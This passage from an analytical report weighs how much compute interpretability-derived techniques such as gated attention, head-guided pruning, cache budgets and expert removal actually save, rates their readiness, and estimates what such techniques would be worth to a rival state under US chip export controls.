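The gate slightly increases the compute needed to run a model. In the 15-billion-weight model it added 201 million weights, about 8% of the 2.54 billion that each token uses. It can save compute only indirectly, for example if a gated model reaches the same quality with less training.

The experiment by Peng and colleagues suggests that gating saves almost no training tokens once training is long enough. One comparison by Qiu and colleagues seems to show a saving factor of 2.5, since a 48-layer gated model had a lower perplexity after 400 billion tokens (7.29) than the ungated one after a trillion (7.36). But the longer run used batches four times as large, so it made fewer weight updates, and it scored 2 points higher on MMLU.

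The large compute savings in Alibaba's models come from other changes. A news summary, *Qwen3-Next employs hybrid attention for long context inputs*, reports that the 80-billion-weight model matches dense 32-billion-weight models with less than 10% of their training compute. The model uses only 3 billion weights per token, and 3/32 is 9.4%, so the mixture of experts could account for the whole saving. The summary also reports that inference is over ten times faster on inputs longer than 32,000 tokens. Much of that speedup probably comes from replacing three quarters of the attention layers with a kind that needs less compute. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next* announcement lists the attention design, the mixture of experts and the stability measures as separate improvements.

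The gate could cut costs most directly by letting models store numbers at lower precision. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, concludes that gating makes low-bit storage reliable in cases where it would fail on standard transformers. But engineers can get part of the memory saving from existing workarounds, without a gate.

### Would trial and error have found the gate?

Gates have been common in neural networks since the 1990s. Qiu and colleagues started from an odd result in an earlier design called Switch Heads, which used a gate to choose between several versions of an attention head. When they reduced it to one version, leaving the gate nothing to choose between, most of the gain remained. They then compared over 30 variants.

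Interpretability did lead to a gate earlier. In 2023, Bondarenko and colleagues added one to smaller language and image models to remove outliers, and their paper's subtitle refers to "helping attention heads do nothing". Qiu and colleagues name that paper as the work closest to theirs. In 2025, interpretability mainly added an explanation, which was incomplete. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, published after the gate had gone into production, Kim, Shin and Park (2026) call that explanation "largely phenomenological" and offer a mathematical account of why the gate weakens sinks in particular.

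The design by Peng and colleagues that strengthens the sink depends much more on interpretability, because they derived it from the circuit they had traced. So far it has no lasting advantage.

### Induction heads and the search for a cheaper transformer

An induction head continues a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. Suppose a text mentions "Zoltan Kodaly" and later repeats "Zoltan". In an early layer, a Previous Token head marks "Kodaly" as the token that followed "Zoltan". In a later layer, the induction head uses that mark to find "Kodaly" and copies it. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic described the mechanism in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022).

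The finding mattered to people who wanted to replace attention. Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so its total compute grows with the square of the text's length. A state-space model instead updates a fixed-size summary as it reads, so its compute grows roughly in proportion to length. But a fixed-size summary can easily lose exact pairs, such as a first name and its surname. A simple test of this, associative recall, gives a model a list like "a 2, c 4, b 3" and then "a". The right answer is 2.

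Hungry Hungry Hippos, or H3, appeared in December 2022. According to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post, the H3 paper sketches a two-layer attention model that solves associative recall and credits the induction-head work for the idea. The designers then built a layer from state-space units that could also solve the task, by multiplying signals together to compare tokens. Hyena built on H3 in 2023, and the Hyena paper says the work "would not have been possible" without research on the mechanisms of transformers, among other things.

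The post also started a debate about whether to publish interpretability research. Its author thought this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art. One commenter knew of no capability gain credited to interpretability that had lasted as models grew.

That judgement holds for H3 and Hyena but not for the broader idea. *dQwen3.5* (2026) describes a growing class of models that mix attention with recurrent layers, which also keep a fixed-size summary. Qwen3.5 has three such layers, called Gated DeltaNet, for every attention layer, and Kimi K3 has a similar mix. Only the attention layers need a cache that grows with the text, so the cache takes about 25% of the usual memory, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026). In *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), the hybrid beat a full-attention model on 8 of 9 selected benchmarks.

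Gated DeltaNet treats the same problem as one of associative recall. Its summary is a table that stores values under keys. To store a new value under a key, the layer looks up what the table already returns for that key and writes only the difference, so repeated entries don't accumulate. *ArchSpace* (2026) lists head sizes for Qwen3.5 that give each Gated DeltaNet head a table of 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers. One key-value head in the model's full-attention layers stores the same amount for 32 tokens.

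These layers are related to H3, but there is little sign that they came from its use of induction heads. The title of the paper that introduced Gated DeltaNet presents it as an improvement on Mamba-2, a later state-space model. Tri Dao co-wrote both the H3 and Mamba-2 papers, so some ideas may have carried over. But *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* traces the view of linear attention as a memory for keys and values to work from 2021, which predates Anthropic's paper. *What Broke & Why* reports that three teams arrived at the three-to-one mix independently, and that Alibaba chose it by training and comparing variants.

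Researchers would therefore probably have found today's hybrids without the discovery of induction heads. The finding did give them a test that takes little compute, since they can try a tiny model on associative recall long before paying for a full training run. The test probably prevented some failed experiments, but nobody has measured how many.

### Results for one model and ideas for any model

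A pruning mask lists which weights to remove from one model and is useless for a model with different weights. A steering vector is also specific to the model it came from, and a list of retrieval heads carries over only to fine-tuned versions of the same model. Anyone who receives these needs the matching weights or has to repeat the analysis on another model.

A design insight such as the gate is one line of algebra that anyone training a new model can use. It is of little use to someone who only runs existing models, because a model must be trained with the gate in place. It is also hard to keep secret once a developer releases a model with open weights, because the software that runs the model has to include the gate. Alibaba published the gate along with code and models, so a rival state would learn nothing new if someone disclosed it now.

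Anyone who received an unpublished insight would save the cost of finding it, which can be small. Qiu and colleagues list about 20 variants of their 15-billion-weight model. Each training run took roughly 6 × 2.54 billion × 400 billion = 6 × 10²¹ operations, or about 5,000 hours on an H100 at a third of its peak speed. At $2 an hour, all 20 would cost about $200,000. An insight's value therefore depends mostly on how much it saves in each later training run, which is uncertain for the gate.

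## Measuring the saving and rating how ready each technique is

Researchers report the gains from these techniques as weights set to zero, cache kept, tokens written, or points of accuracy over another method, but an operator pays for chips and the time they run. To turn a reported gain into a saving factor, someone has to measure how much compute a finished piece of work takes with and without the technique, at the same quality.

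### The measuring procedure

1. Choose the tasks and the quality the model must reach on each of them before compressing anything. Include long answers and any format rules that the product enforces.
2. Fix the chip, the serving software, the number of simultaneous requests and the lengths of prompts and answers.
3. Run the compressed model and record chip time, peak memory and tokens written. Count an answer only if it meets the standard.
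4. Take the best ordinary compression methods, push each one until its quality falls to the same level, and measure it in the same way.
5. Add the one-off cost of the search, spread over the tasks the model will do.

In symbols, the cost per completed task is

K = *c*/*q* + *C*/*N*,

where *c* is the cost of one answer, *q* the share of answers that meet the standard, *C* the cost of the search and *N* the number of tasks the model completes in its lifetime. The saving factor is K for the best ordinary method divided by K for the new technique. Comparing with the dense model instead would credit the technique with savings that the operator could have had anyway.

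Dividing by *q* assumes that the operator can spot a bad answer and retry with the same chance of success. This assumption favors a damaged model, because a prompt that fails once is likely to fail again. If *q* differs much between two models, their quality is not equal, so the comparison isn't valid.

The share of weights removed can be a misleading measure of the saving. Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026), in *Prune, Don't Merge*, compressed Qwen3-30B, a mixture-of-experts model, and tested it on five tasks from the web-hosting company Hostinger, one of which was writing marketing emails as web pages. The original model wrote 5.7 million tokens for 2,000 emails, and 88.7% of the emails passed the format checks, so each usable email took about 3,200 tokens. A version with half its experts merged into the others wrote 11.4 million tokens, largely because 215 answers repeated themselves until they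 hit the length limit. Only 34.4% of its emails passed, so each usable email took about 16,500 tokens. Merging cut the memory needed for the weights by about half but increased the tokens per usable email about fivefold.

### Why scattered zeros bring little speed

A graphics chip (GPU) does most of its arithmetic on tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once and can't skip a zero in the middle of a block. To skip zeros, software has to handle the remaining weights one by one on the general-purpose cores, which are about 16 times slower. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) puts the speed of an H100's tensor cores at about 989 trillion operations per second and that of the rest of the chip at about 60 trillion. Counting only arithmetic, skipping zeros is faster when fewer than about 6% of the weights remain.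 Gao and colleagues found that in practice it was faster only below 1%.

Language models break long before that point. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models*, give the perplexity of a 7-billion-weight Llama model after pruning with Wanda:

| Zeros | Arrangement | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 5.47 |
| 50% | Scattered | 7.79 |
| 50% | Two in every four weights | 11.6 |
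| 60% | Scattered | 15.3 |
| 70% | Scattered | 214.9 |

Scattered zeros also save less memory than one might expect, because the software must store the position of every remaining weight. Lu and colleagues note that at 50% sparsity these positions can take as much space as the weights themselves. A more compact scheme uses one extra bit per weight to mark whether it is zero. If each weight takes *b* bits and a share *s* of them are zero, the average storage per weight is

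(1 − *s*) × *b* + 1 bits,

which is less than *b* only if *s* is greater than 1/*b*. For 16-bit weights the threshold is 6%, but for 4-bit weights it is 25%. CAP, which zeroes weights by head score, works best between 10% and 30%. At 20% sparsity, a 4-bit model stored this way takes 4.2 bits per weight, so it is larger than the model before pruning.

Engineers have recently narrowed the speed gap between sparse and dense multiplication. According to Lu and colleagues, no earlier GPU program for sparse matrices beat ordinary dense multiplication at around 50% sparsity. Theirs does on an H100 while the model writes, but it is slower than dense multiplication while the model reads a prompt. It packs most of the nonzero weights into a regular pattern that tensor cores can process, moves another 17.7% of them into empty slots in that pattern, and handles the last 1% or so separately. It also cut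 peak memory by about 21% on OPT-30B, a model from Meta. The speed-ups they report for whole models, up to 1.41 times, are relative to other sparse programs, so they don't measure the saving over the dense model.

Regular patterns of zeros suit the hardware better. Recent Nvidia chips support the pattern with two zeros in every four weights. *SlideSparse* (2026) measured matrix multiplications with this pattern at 1.16 to 2.00 times dense speed on an A100, depending on the size of the matrices. But as the table above shows, the pattern reduces quality more than the same number of scattered zeros. Patterns with fewer zeros reduce quality less but also save less. At 20% sparsity, with two zeros in every ten weights, speed ranged from 0.70 to 1.19 times dense. Even if an engineer could arrange CAP's zeros this way without losing quality, multiplication would be at most a fifth faster in these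 tests, and small matrices would run slower than dense ones.

Matrices also run faster when their zeros are grouped in large blocks. *Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models* (2026) reports 1.49 times dense throughput with blocks of 16 × 16 weights and 2.33 times with blocks of 64 × 64, using custom software and matrices with 5% non-zero entries. The blocks were placed at random, so the test measures speed but not quality. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) attributes the difficulty of speeding up sparse models to a "fundamental mismatch" between scattered zeros and GPUs, and offers new software to reduce it.

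Zeroing weights saves more on some other hardware. *Leave it to the Specialist* (2025) found that Llama-2-7B ran about four times as fast on ordinary processors (CPUs) when 90% of its weights were zero. It also notes that the chip company Cerebras builds hardware for scattered zeros. But pruning with Wanda severely damaged a model of this size at only 70% zeros, so a model with 90% zeros needs further training to recover.

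Sheth and colleagues didn't measure the speed of the models they pruned with CAP, and they describe hardware and software support for scattered zeros as still maturing. At the sparsities they recommend, the saving factor on a standard GPU is probably close to one.

### When the search pays for itself

A technique that reduces the compute needed to run a model saves compute overall only once the savings exceed the compute used in the search. Exact scoring of the heads in an 8-billion-weight Llama model takes 393,216 forward passes. If the pruned model uses a fraction *s* less compute per pass, it makes up for the search after 393,216/*s* passes of the same length.

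| Saving per pass | Passes to break even | Tokens, at 300 per pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 million | 590 million |
| 5% | 7.9 million | 2.4 billion |
| 1% | 39 million | 12 billion |
| None | Never | Never |

The search costs about 3 dollars of chip time, which a service that processes 100 million tokens a day would recover in six days at a saving of 20%. For a busy service, even a 1% saving would repay it. The last row is the relevant one for CAP on a GPU, because the search never pays for itself if scattered zeros don't make a pass cheaper.

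Pruning takes more compute than a single search. An engineer who repeats the scoring on five draws of calibration examples needs 9.8 million passes to break even at 20%, and every new version of the model needs a new search. Testing the pruned model also takes compute. Sheth and colleagues saved some compute by storing the head scores and reusing them at each sparsity level.

Human work probably costs more than any of these. Gao and colleagues spent roughly one researcher-day on each circuit they interpreted by hand, in small models designed to be easy to interpret. A researcher-day costs far more than 3 dollars, and it adds to the cost of any method that starts from a known circuit, such as circuit distillation.

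Distillation from outputs takes much more compute at the start. Nvidia used 94 billion tokens to make Minitron 4B from Llama 3.1 8B. Training the student takes about 6 operations per weight for each token, and running the teacher takes about 2, so the total is about 3.8 × 10²¹ operations. That is 3,100 hours on an H100 at a third of its peak speed, which costs about $6,300 at $2 an hour. The student needs about 8 billion fewer operations per token than the teacher, so it saves as much compute as its training used after about 470 billion tokens. Reaching that point would take 13 years at 100 million tokens a day, or about seven weeks at 10 billion a day. The small model is worth making only if many people use it, which is one reason companies release such models publicly.

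### What ordinary compression achieves

**Quantization** stores each number in fewer bits. At 4 bits instead of 16, the weights of Llama 3.1 8B take about 4 GB instead of 16 GB. Reading the weights also becomes up to four times as fast, which speeds up text generation when memory speed is the limit. The KV cache shrinks only if the engineer quantizes it as well.

Quantization is now so common that other compression research starts from quantized models. In *REAP the Experts*, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) used copies of Kimi-K2 with 4-bit weights and Qwen3-Coder-480B with 8-bit numbers. Kimi-K2's 1,026 billion weights take 513 GB at 4 bits, compared with 2,053 GB at 16 bits. Lasby and colleagues report no scores for the unquantized models, so their results don't measure how quantization itself affected quality. Rasymas and Kvedaras cite research which found that quantization harms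 performance in languages with non-Latin scripts more than automatic scores suggest.

**Structured pruning followed by distillation** produced Minitron 4B, which has about half the weights of its teacher and so needs about half the memory and arithmetic on any chip. It doesn't match its teacher on every task, so this isn't strictly a saving at equal quality.

**Expert removal** shrinks mixture-of-experts models, which must hold all their alternative MLP blocks (the experts) in memory even though a router sends each token to only a few. Lasby and colleagues, most of them at Cerebras, proposed a score called REAP:

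S*ⱼ* = average of *gⱼ*(*x*) × ‖*fⱼ*(*x*)‖, over the tokens *x* that the router sends to expert *j*,

where *gⱼ* is the weight the router gives the expert and ‖*fⱼ*‖ the length of the expert's output. They delete the experts with the lowest scores in each layer, together with their entries in the router, and don't retrain the model. Because the average covers only the tokens that reach an expert, a specialist that works rarely but contributes a lot can still score high. The score doesn't require any knowledge of what an expert does, so REAP counts as ordinary compression under the stricter test of interpretability.

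The table gives their results on two large models, in percent. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. The multi-turn test measures how well a model uses tools over a longer conversation.

| Model | Experts removed | Code generation | SWE-bench Verified | Multi-turn tool use | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | None | 63.6 | 54.0 | 38.0 | 75.0 |
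| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 25% | 62.4 | 54.0 | 39.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 50% | 61.9 | 52.2 | 37.1 | 69.2 |
| Kimi-K2 | None | 63.1 | 55.4 | 35.5 | 78.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 25% | 64.0 | 58.0 | 26.3 | 77.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 50% | 62.4 | 57.6 | 16.4 | 64.3 |

Qwen3-Coder and Kimi-K2 kept nearly all their coding ability after Lasby and colleagues removed half their experts, but Kimi-K2's score on multi-turn tool use fell by more than half, and it lost 14 points on multiple-choice questions. The claim of near-lossless compression holds for coding, the task on which they calibrated their method for choosing which experts to remove. When they calibrated on general web text instead, code generation collapsed, and several compressed models scored zero. The method also did far better than removing the half of the experts that the router used least, which cut Qwen3-Coder's code generation score to 1%.

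Rasymas and Kvedaras independently tested expert pruning, using calibration data from Hostinger's own traffic and 2,000 examples per task. On the two writing tasks, Qwen3-30B kept 93.6% of its quality with a quarter of its experts removed, and 70.3% with half removed. Lasby and colleagues had found that the same model kept 97% of its code-generation score with half removed, so a benchmark can make the method look much safer than it is for other work. With half the experts removed, 92% of the quality loss on emails came from broken format rules, such as invalid data files and pages too wide for a phone. Emails that followed the rules were almost as good as before pruning. On another task, writing short descriptions of web addresses in many languages, the pruned models increasingly copied the prompt's English opening words and then continued in the right language.

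Rasymas and Kvedaras also compared REAP with REAM, which merges the weaker experts into the stronger ones instead of deleting them. The REAM paper reports slightly better writing scores than REAP at 25%, using the best of ten calibration mixtures. On Hostinger's tasks, REAP was significantly better in 16 of 20 comparisons and REAM in 2. The exact margins are uncertain because Rasymas and Kvedaras had to adapt REAM's code to their models and made each compressed model only once, but gaps of up to 30 points are unlikely to be due to chance.

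REAP saves memory. In Qwen3-30B, each token uses 8 of the 128 experts in a layer, and the experts hold about 29 billion of the model's 30.5 billion weights. Removing a quarter of them shrinks the model from 61 GB to about 47 GB, and removing half shrinks it to about 32 GB. The arithmetic per token stays the same, because the router still picks eight experts. A company that needs several chips to hold the weights can therefore use fewer, but a service limited by arithmetic would save nothing. Kimi-K2 at 4 bits, for example, needs at least seven 80 GB chips, or four with half the experts removed, not counting the KV cache. Rasymas and Kvedaras did not measure serving memory or speed, so even for this method the saving in a running service is still an estimate.

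The method is already in use. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) started from three public REAP versions of the same model, with 448, 384 and 288 experts per layer. The researchers worked out which experts each version had kept by matching its router entries against the original model's, without computing any REAP scores.

Engineers can combine these methods. For example, storing Kimi-K2 in 4 bits instead of 16 and removing a quarter of its experts cuts the memory for its weights by a factor of about 5.3. The quality losses don't simply add up, so the combination needs its own test. Still, an interpretability method has to improve on baselines like this one.

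### A five-step scale of readiness

The steps are:

1. The technique works on one small model or model family.
2. It works on several open models.
3. It beats ordinary compression at equal measured cost, and another team has replicated the result.
4. It works on current large mixture-of-experts models and reasoning models.
5. Someone has documented its use in a released or served model.

Step 3 includes a test by another team because original papers and outside tests sometimes disagree, as they do for REAM. The table gives the highest step each technique has reached and notes any step it skipped. Scoring methods such as exact ablation and attribution patching save nothing by themselves, so the table omits them. The last three rows are ordinary methods, included for comparison.

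| Technique | Step | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning budgets from "capability density" | Below 1 | The only test, on GPT-2 Medium, found no benefit |
| Training a student to look where its teacher looks | Below 1 | Decisions became easier to trace, but the students did not detectably improve |
| Copying a teacher's circuit | 1 | One model family and two narrow tasks, and training on public data did about as well |
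| Deleting single attention heads by importance | 2 | Several models tolerate it, but it removes few weights, and shared keys keep the cache from shrinking |
| Weight pruning guided by head scores (CAP) | 2 | Two open models, with Wanda as the only baseline and no speed test; it seemed worse than Wanda on a mixture-of-experts model |
| Weight pruning by relevance propagation | 2 | Three open models, but Wanda did slightly better and takes far less compute |
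| Removing whole attention blocks | 2 | Five open models, but only on easy tasks |
| Trained vectors that carry a skill | 2 | Two model families; they save storage and very little training compute |
| Steering vectors that shorten reasoning | 2 | Several teams cut tokens on models up to 32 billion weights, but at that size an instruction to be brief cut about as many |
| Cache budgets by head role | 2, partly 3 | They beat methods that ignore head roles at equal cache size, and other teams have re-run one of them, but nobody has compared costs with newer attention designs |
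| Using associative recall to design new layers | 2 | It helped to produce Hungry Hungry Hippos and Hyena, which did not replace the transformer |
| Gated attention | 5, skipping 3 | Alibaba's Qwen models and Kimi K3 use it, but it saves little compute directly and its quality gain vanished in one longer test |
| Quantization | 5 | Publishers release large models in 8-bit and 4-bit form |
| Structured pruning, then distillation | 5 | Nvidia released Minitron 4B |
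| Expert removal | 5 | It works on models of up to a trillion weights, an outside team has tested it, and public versions exist |

Most interpretability-guided techniques stop at step 2. Few papers make the comparison that step 3 requires, and when researchers made it for pruning, Wanda usually did as well as the interpretability-guided methods. Zhang and colleagues collected over 200 papers on putting interpretability to use, so lack of effort doesn't explain this, though only some of those papers are about efficiency.

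Some ratings may be too low, because companies that serve closed models rarely publish how they run them. Cache budgets seem closest to earning a higher rating. A test at equal chip time on a recent model that mixes attention with recurrent layers would show whether cache budgets add anything to that design.

For gated attention, step 5 means that Alibaba's engineers found the gate worth keeping, not that it makes models cheaper by any known factor.

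### Models built to be understood

Gao and colleagues found that the models easiest to understand were among the least efficient, which suggests that understanding a model does not generally make it cheaper to run. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore has only a few connections, which makes it much easier to follow what it does.

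The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it when everything outside the circuit was fixed at its average activation (mean-ablated). At the same accuracy, the circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. One circuit, which decides whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark, has 12 parts and 9 connections. In this circuit, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another detects which kind it is, and an attention head copies the kind to the end of the text.

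The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, in both training and use. That is a saving factor of 0.01 to 0.001.

Some of this inefficiency may be temporary. Gao and colleagues write that many neurons in their models die during training and that better software would help. But they argue that sparse models can never be as efficient as dense ones. Even a chip built for scattered weights would need extra wiring to bring each weight to the right place, and that wiring takes up space that a dense chip uses for arithmetic. Sparse training also requires computing updates for all the weights to work out which ones to keep.

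A common hypothesis is that dense models store many features in the same neurons, which lets a small network do the work of a larger one but makes each neuron hard to interpret. If that is right, making a whole model readable may remove some of its efficiency, so it may not run faster as a result. This matters less for a method such as a head-by-head cache, which needs only one fact about each head and leaves the dense weights as they are.

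Findings from a sparse model can still apply to an ordinary, dense one. One of the sparse models counts open brackets by averaging a signal over the whole text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. This happened, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistakes. The researchers also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense model, with a "bridge" at each layer that translates between the two models' activations. By changing one channel in a sparse model, they could make the dense one more likely to close a string with a single quotation mark instead of a double one. These were early tests on a four-layer model, meant to explain the dense model, not to make it cheaper.

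## Estimating the compute a rival state would gain

If a laboratory shows one of these techniques to a rival state, the compute the rival gains depends on what exactly it receives, whether it already had something as good, how much of its work the technique speeds up, and how quickly costs are falling anyway. An analyst can work through these factors in order and reach an estimate in days or months. China is the obvious example, because US chip controls mainly target it and its companies publish a good deal of this research.

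### What can be handed over

| Handed over | What the receiver can do with it | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| A general method, such as a test for finding retrieval heads, or a design idea | Apply it to any model whose weights it holds, or to the next model it trains | Engineers, and for a design idea a training run |
| Code for the method | The same, some weeks sooner | Engineers to adapt it |
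| Findings about an open model, such as a list of heads to cut | Use them on that model and its fine-tuned versions | Nothing, since anyone can download the weights |
| Findings about a closed model | Prune and steer nothing; perhaps pick up a design idea | The model's weights |
| The weights of a closed model | Run the model, and analyze it with any published method | Chips to run it on |

A rival state gains little from findings about an open model, because it could produce them itself. The findings save it only the compute for a one-time search, which is small compared with what a busy service uses to run the model.

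Without the weights, a rival can't use a map of a closed model's circuits to prune that model, but the map can still reveal a design idea. If it showed that the attention heads have a gate after the weighted sum, the rival could try the same gate in its own next model. An analyst should therefore count that part of the map as a general method.

Weights need a separate calculation because a state that receives them skips the training run and can do all the interpretability work itself. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes the full release of a model's weights as an irreversible spread of its capabilities. The rest of this estimate covers only methods and code.

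### What the rival already has

A technique adds to a rival's effective compute only if it is more efficient than what the rival would otherwise use. Pruning based on attention-head scores, setting cache budgets by head role, steering vectors and circuit distillation all come from public papers, many of them with code. Explaining one of these methods to a rival therefore mainly saves it reading time.

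Some of these methods come from Chinese companies. Seven Huawei researchers developed RazorAttention, which keeps a full cache only for retrieval heads. Tang and colleagues write that earlier work on induction heads gave them the idea. They tested the method on Llama and on two Chinese model families, Qwen and Baichuan. On the 72-billion-weight Qwen1.5, it averaged 45.97 on the LongBench tasks, against 46.15 with the full cache. They also designed it to work with FlashAttention, a widely used fast attention program. Earlier methods could not do so because they need to read the attention proportions. So by 2024 a Chinese company had used a published finding about how models work to create its own compression method for Chinese models.

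The gated attention paper had 13 authors, nine in Alibaba's Qwen team and the other four at Edinburgh, Stanford, MIT and Tsinghua. Qiu and colleagues released code and models, so in this case American laboratories can use Chinese work for free.

Chinese developers also have less need for some of these techniques. DeepSeek's latent attention and the hybrid layers in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and in Kimi K3 already shrink the cache, so a rival that builds such models gains less from a method that trims the cache of a standard transformer.

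A rival has more methods than its published work shows, because companies keep some to themselves. For an unpublished technique, the analyst has to guess the chance *p* that the rival already has an equally good one, and multiply the final number of days by 1 − *p*.

### The saving across a whole budget

Let *s* be the saving factor over the best method the rival already has, and *f* the share of its compute that the technique touches. Call the whole budget 1. The touched part shrinks from *f* to *f*/*s* and the rest stays at 1 − *f*, so the same work now takes 1 − *f* + *f*/*s*. The overall factor is

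F = 1/(1 − *f* + *f*/*s*).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. However large *s* is, the gain F cannot exceed 1/(1 − *f*), so a technique that affects 30% of the budget has a maximum gain of 1.43.

The share *f* is limited because a cache method helps only when the request has a long input, the model has ordinary attention layers, and memory is the bottleneck. If 60% of a service's running compute goes to long inputs, and half of that is spent on suitable models, *f* is at most 0.3. Companies rarely publish such breakdowns, so outsiders have to guess.

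When two techniques act on the same share, their saving factors multiply if the techniques don't interfere with each other. Two factors of 1.25 give 1.56 on that share, and F rises from 1.064 with one technique to 1.12 with both. If both techniques remove the same waste, the second adds nothing.

Training and running a model need separate calculations, each with its own *f*, because the compute they require falls at different rates. A steering vector that shortens answers doesn't reduce pretraining compute, and a design idea that reduces training compute may not change the compute used for each answer.

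### Turning a factor into months

A factor of 1.06 is hard to judge alone. One way to judge it is to ask how long the rival would have to wait for ordinary progress to bring the same saving. If the cost of a given result falls G-fold each year, then after *m* months it has fallen by a factor of G^(*m*/12). Setting that equal to F gives

*m* = 12 × ln(F)/ln(G).

The table gives some measured rates for training, converted to yearly factors. The figures come from Pilz and colleagues and from Heim and Pilz's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, which summarizes the same research.

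| What got cheaper | Period | Measured change | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar on AI chips | 2006–2021 | Doubled about every two years | 1.4× |
| Operations to train an image classifier to an early standard | 2012–2019 | Fell by 97.7% | 1.7× |
| Operations to train a better image classifier | 2012–2022 | Halved every nine months | 2.5× |
| Dollars to train an image classifier to 93% accuracy | 2017–2021 | From over $1,000 to $5 | 3.8× |
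| Dollars to match GPT-3 | 2020–2022 | A tenth of the price, by one company's claim | 3.2× |

The last two rows are higher because they include cheaper chips as well as better algorithms. All five rows describe past progress, and four predate current language models. They support a rate of about 3-fold a year for training. The fast case below uses a 6-fold rate, which assumes that progress has sped up since.

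No row measures the whole fall in running costs. Costs fall as chips get cheaper and as smaller models match the performance of older, larger ones, a trend that Pilz and colleagues also describe. The 5- to 10-fold annual fall used below is a working assumption. If costs fell more slowly, every technique would be worth more time.

### Two invented cases

Both cases are invented to show the arithmetic, and neither describes a known technique.

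*A cache method.* A laboratory shares an unpublished way to handle long documents. It needs a fifth less compute than the best method the rival has, so *s* = 1.25, and long documents take 30% of the rival's running compute, so *f* = 0.3. Of every 100 units of compute, 30 become 24 and the other 70 stay as they are. The factor is 100/94 = 1.064. If running costs fall 5-fold a year, that is worth

12 × ln(1.064)/ln(5) = 0.46 months,

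or 14 days. At 10-fold a year it is worth 10 days. If there is a 70% chance that the rival already has an equal method, the expected gain drops to 3 or 4 days.

Suppose a laboratory shares a design insight, a change to the architecture that halves the compute needed to train any model to a given quality. The change applies to the whole training budget, so *f* is 1 and F = 2. That gain equals 4.6 months of ordinary progress if the ordinary rate is 6-fold a year, and 7.6 months if it is 3-fold.

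The design insight is worth 10 to 23 times as much as the cache method. It is also less realistic, since no published interpretability finding comes close to halving training compute. Even the gate lost its quality advantage in one longer test, although it did better than some other ways of adding weights. When Qiu and colleagues added four experts to their 15-billion-weight model, the model grew by 400 million weights, but perplexity improved less than a quarter as much as it did with the gate. The gate is therefore a good use of weights, but this comparison doesn't give *s*. To measure *s*, someone would have to train the ungated model under the same settings until it matched the gated one, and record how much longer that took.

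The calculated gain in compute happens once and does not change the rival's rate of progress. If the rival's own engineers would have found the method a year later, the gain lasts only that year.

### Which input matters most

The table changes one input of the cache case at a time.

| Change | Factor | Days gained, costs falling 5-fold a year | Days gained, 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (*s* = 1.25, *f* = 0.3) | 1.064 | 14 | 10 |
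| Rival already has an equal method (*s* = 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Small edge over the rival's method (*s* = 1.05) | 1.014 | 3 | 2 |
| Large edge (*s* = 2) | 1.18 | 37 | 26 |
| Twice the share (*f* = 0.6) | 1.14 | 29 | 20 |
| Long documents cost nothing at all | 1.43 | 81 | 57 |

The yearly rate matters least. Doubling it from 5-fold to 10-fold cuts the result by only 30%, because it enters through a logarithm. For small savings, the number of days is roughly

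365 × *f* × (1 − 1/*s*)/ln(G),

so the share and the size of the edge count about equally in the formula. In practice the edge is the bigger uncertainty, because it depends on the rival's best alternative, and few papers compare these techniques fairly even with standard methods. An analyst with limited time should spend it on finding out what the rival already uses.

For a design insight, *f* is assumed to be 1, so the estimate depends entirely on *s*. If *s* is estimated at 2 but is really 1.1, then at a rate of 3-fold a year the insight is worth one month instead of seven and a half.

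### A state that cannot buy chips

Measuring the gain in months of ordinary progress assumes that the rival has access to that progress, including better chips. Export controls are meant to block this access, but they still leave gaps after several rule changes in 2026.

The US bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but in January 2026 it loosened the rule for the next tier down. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, now reviews export applications for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The conditions in the Federal Register include a cap on shipments of each product to China and Macau, set at half of what US customers receive. The Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers so that banned parties can't use the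 chips remotely.

The administration approved nearly 900,000 chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) breaks down the approvals using records that a House committee released. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips, and the approvals included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. It is unclear how many arrived. In November, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as China builds its own chips, which he said were many years behind. Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer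 to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

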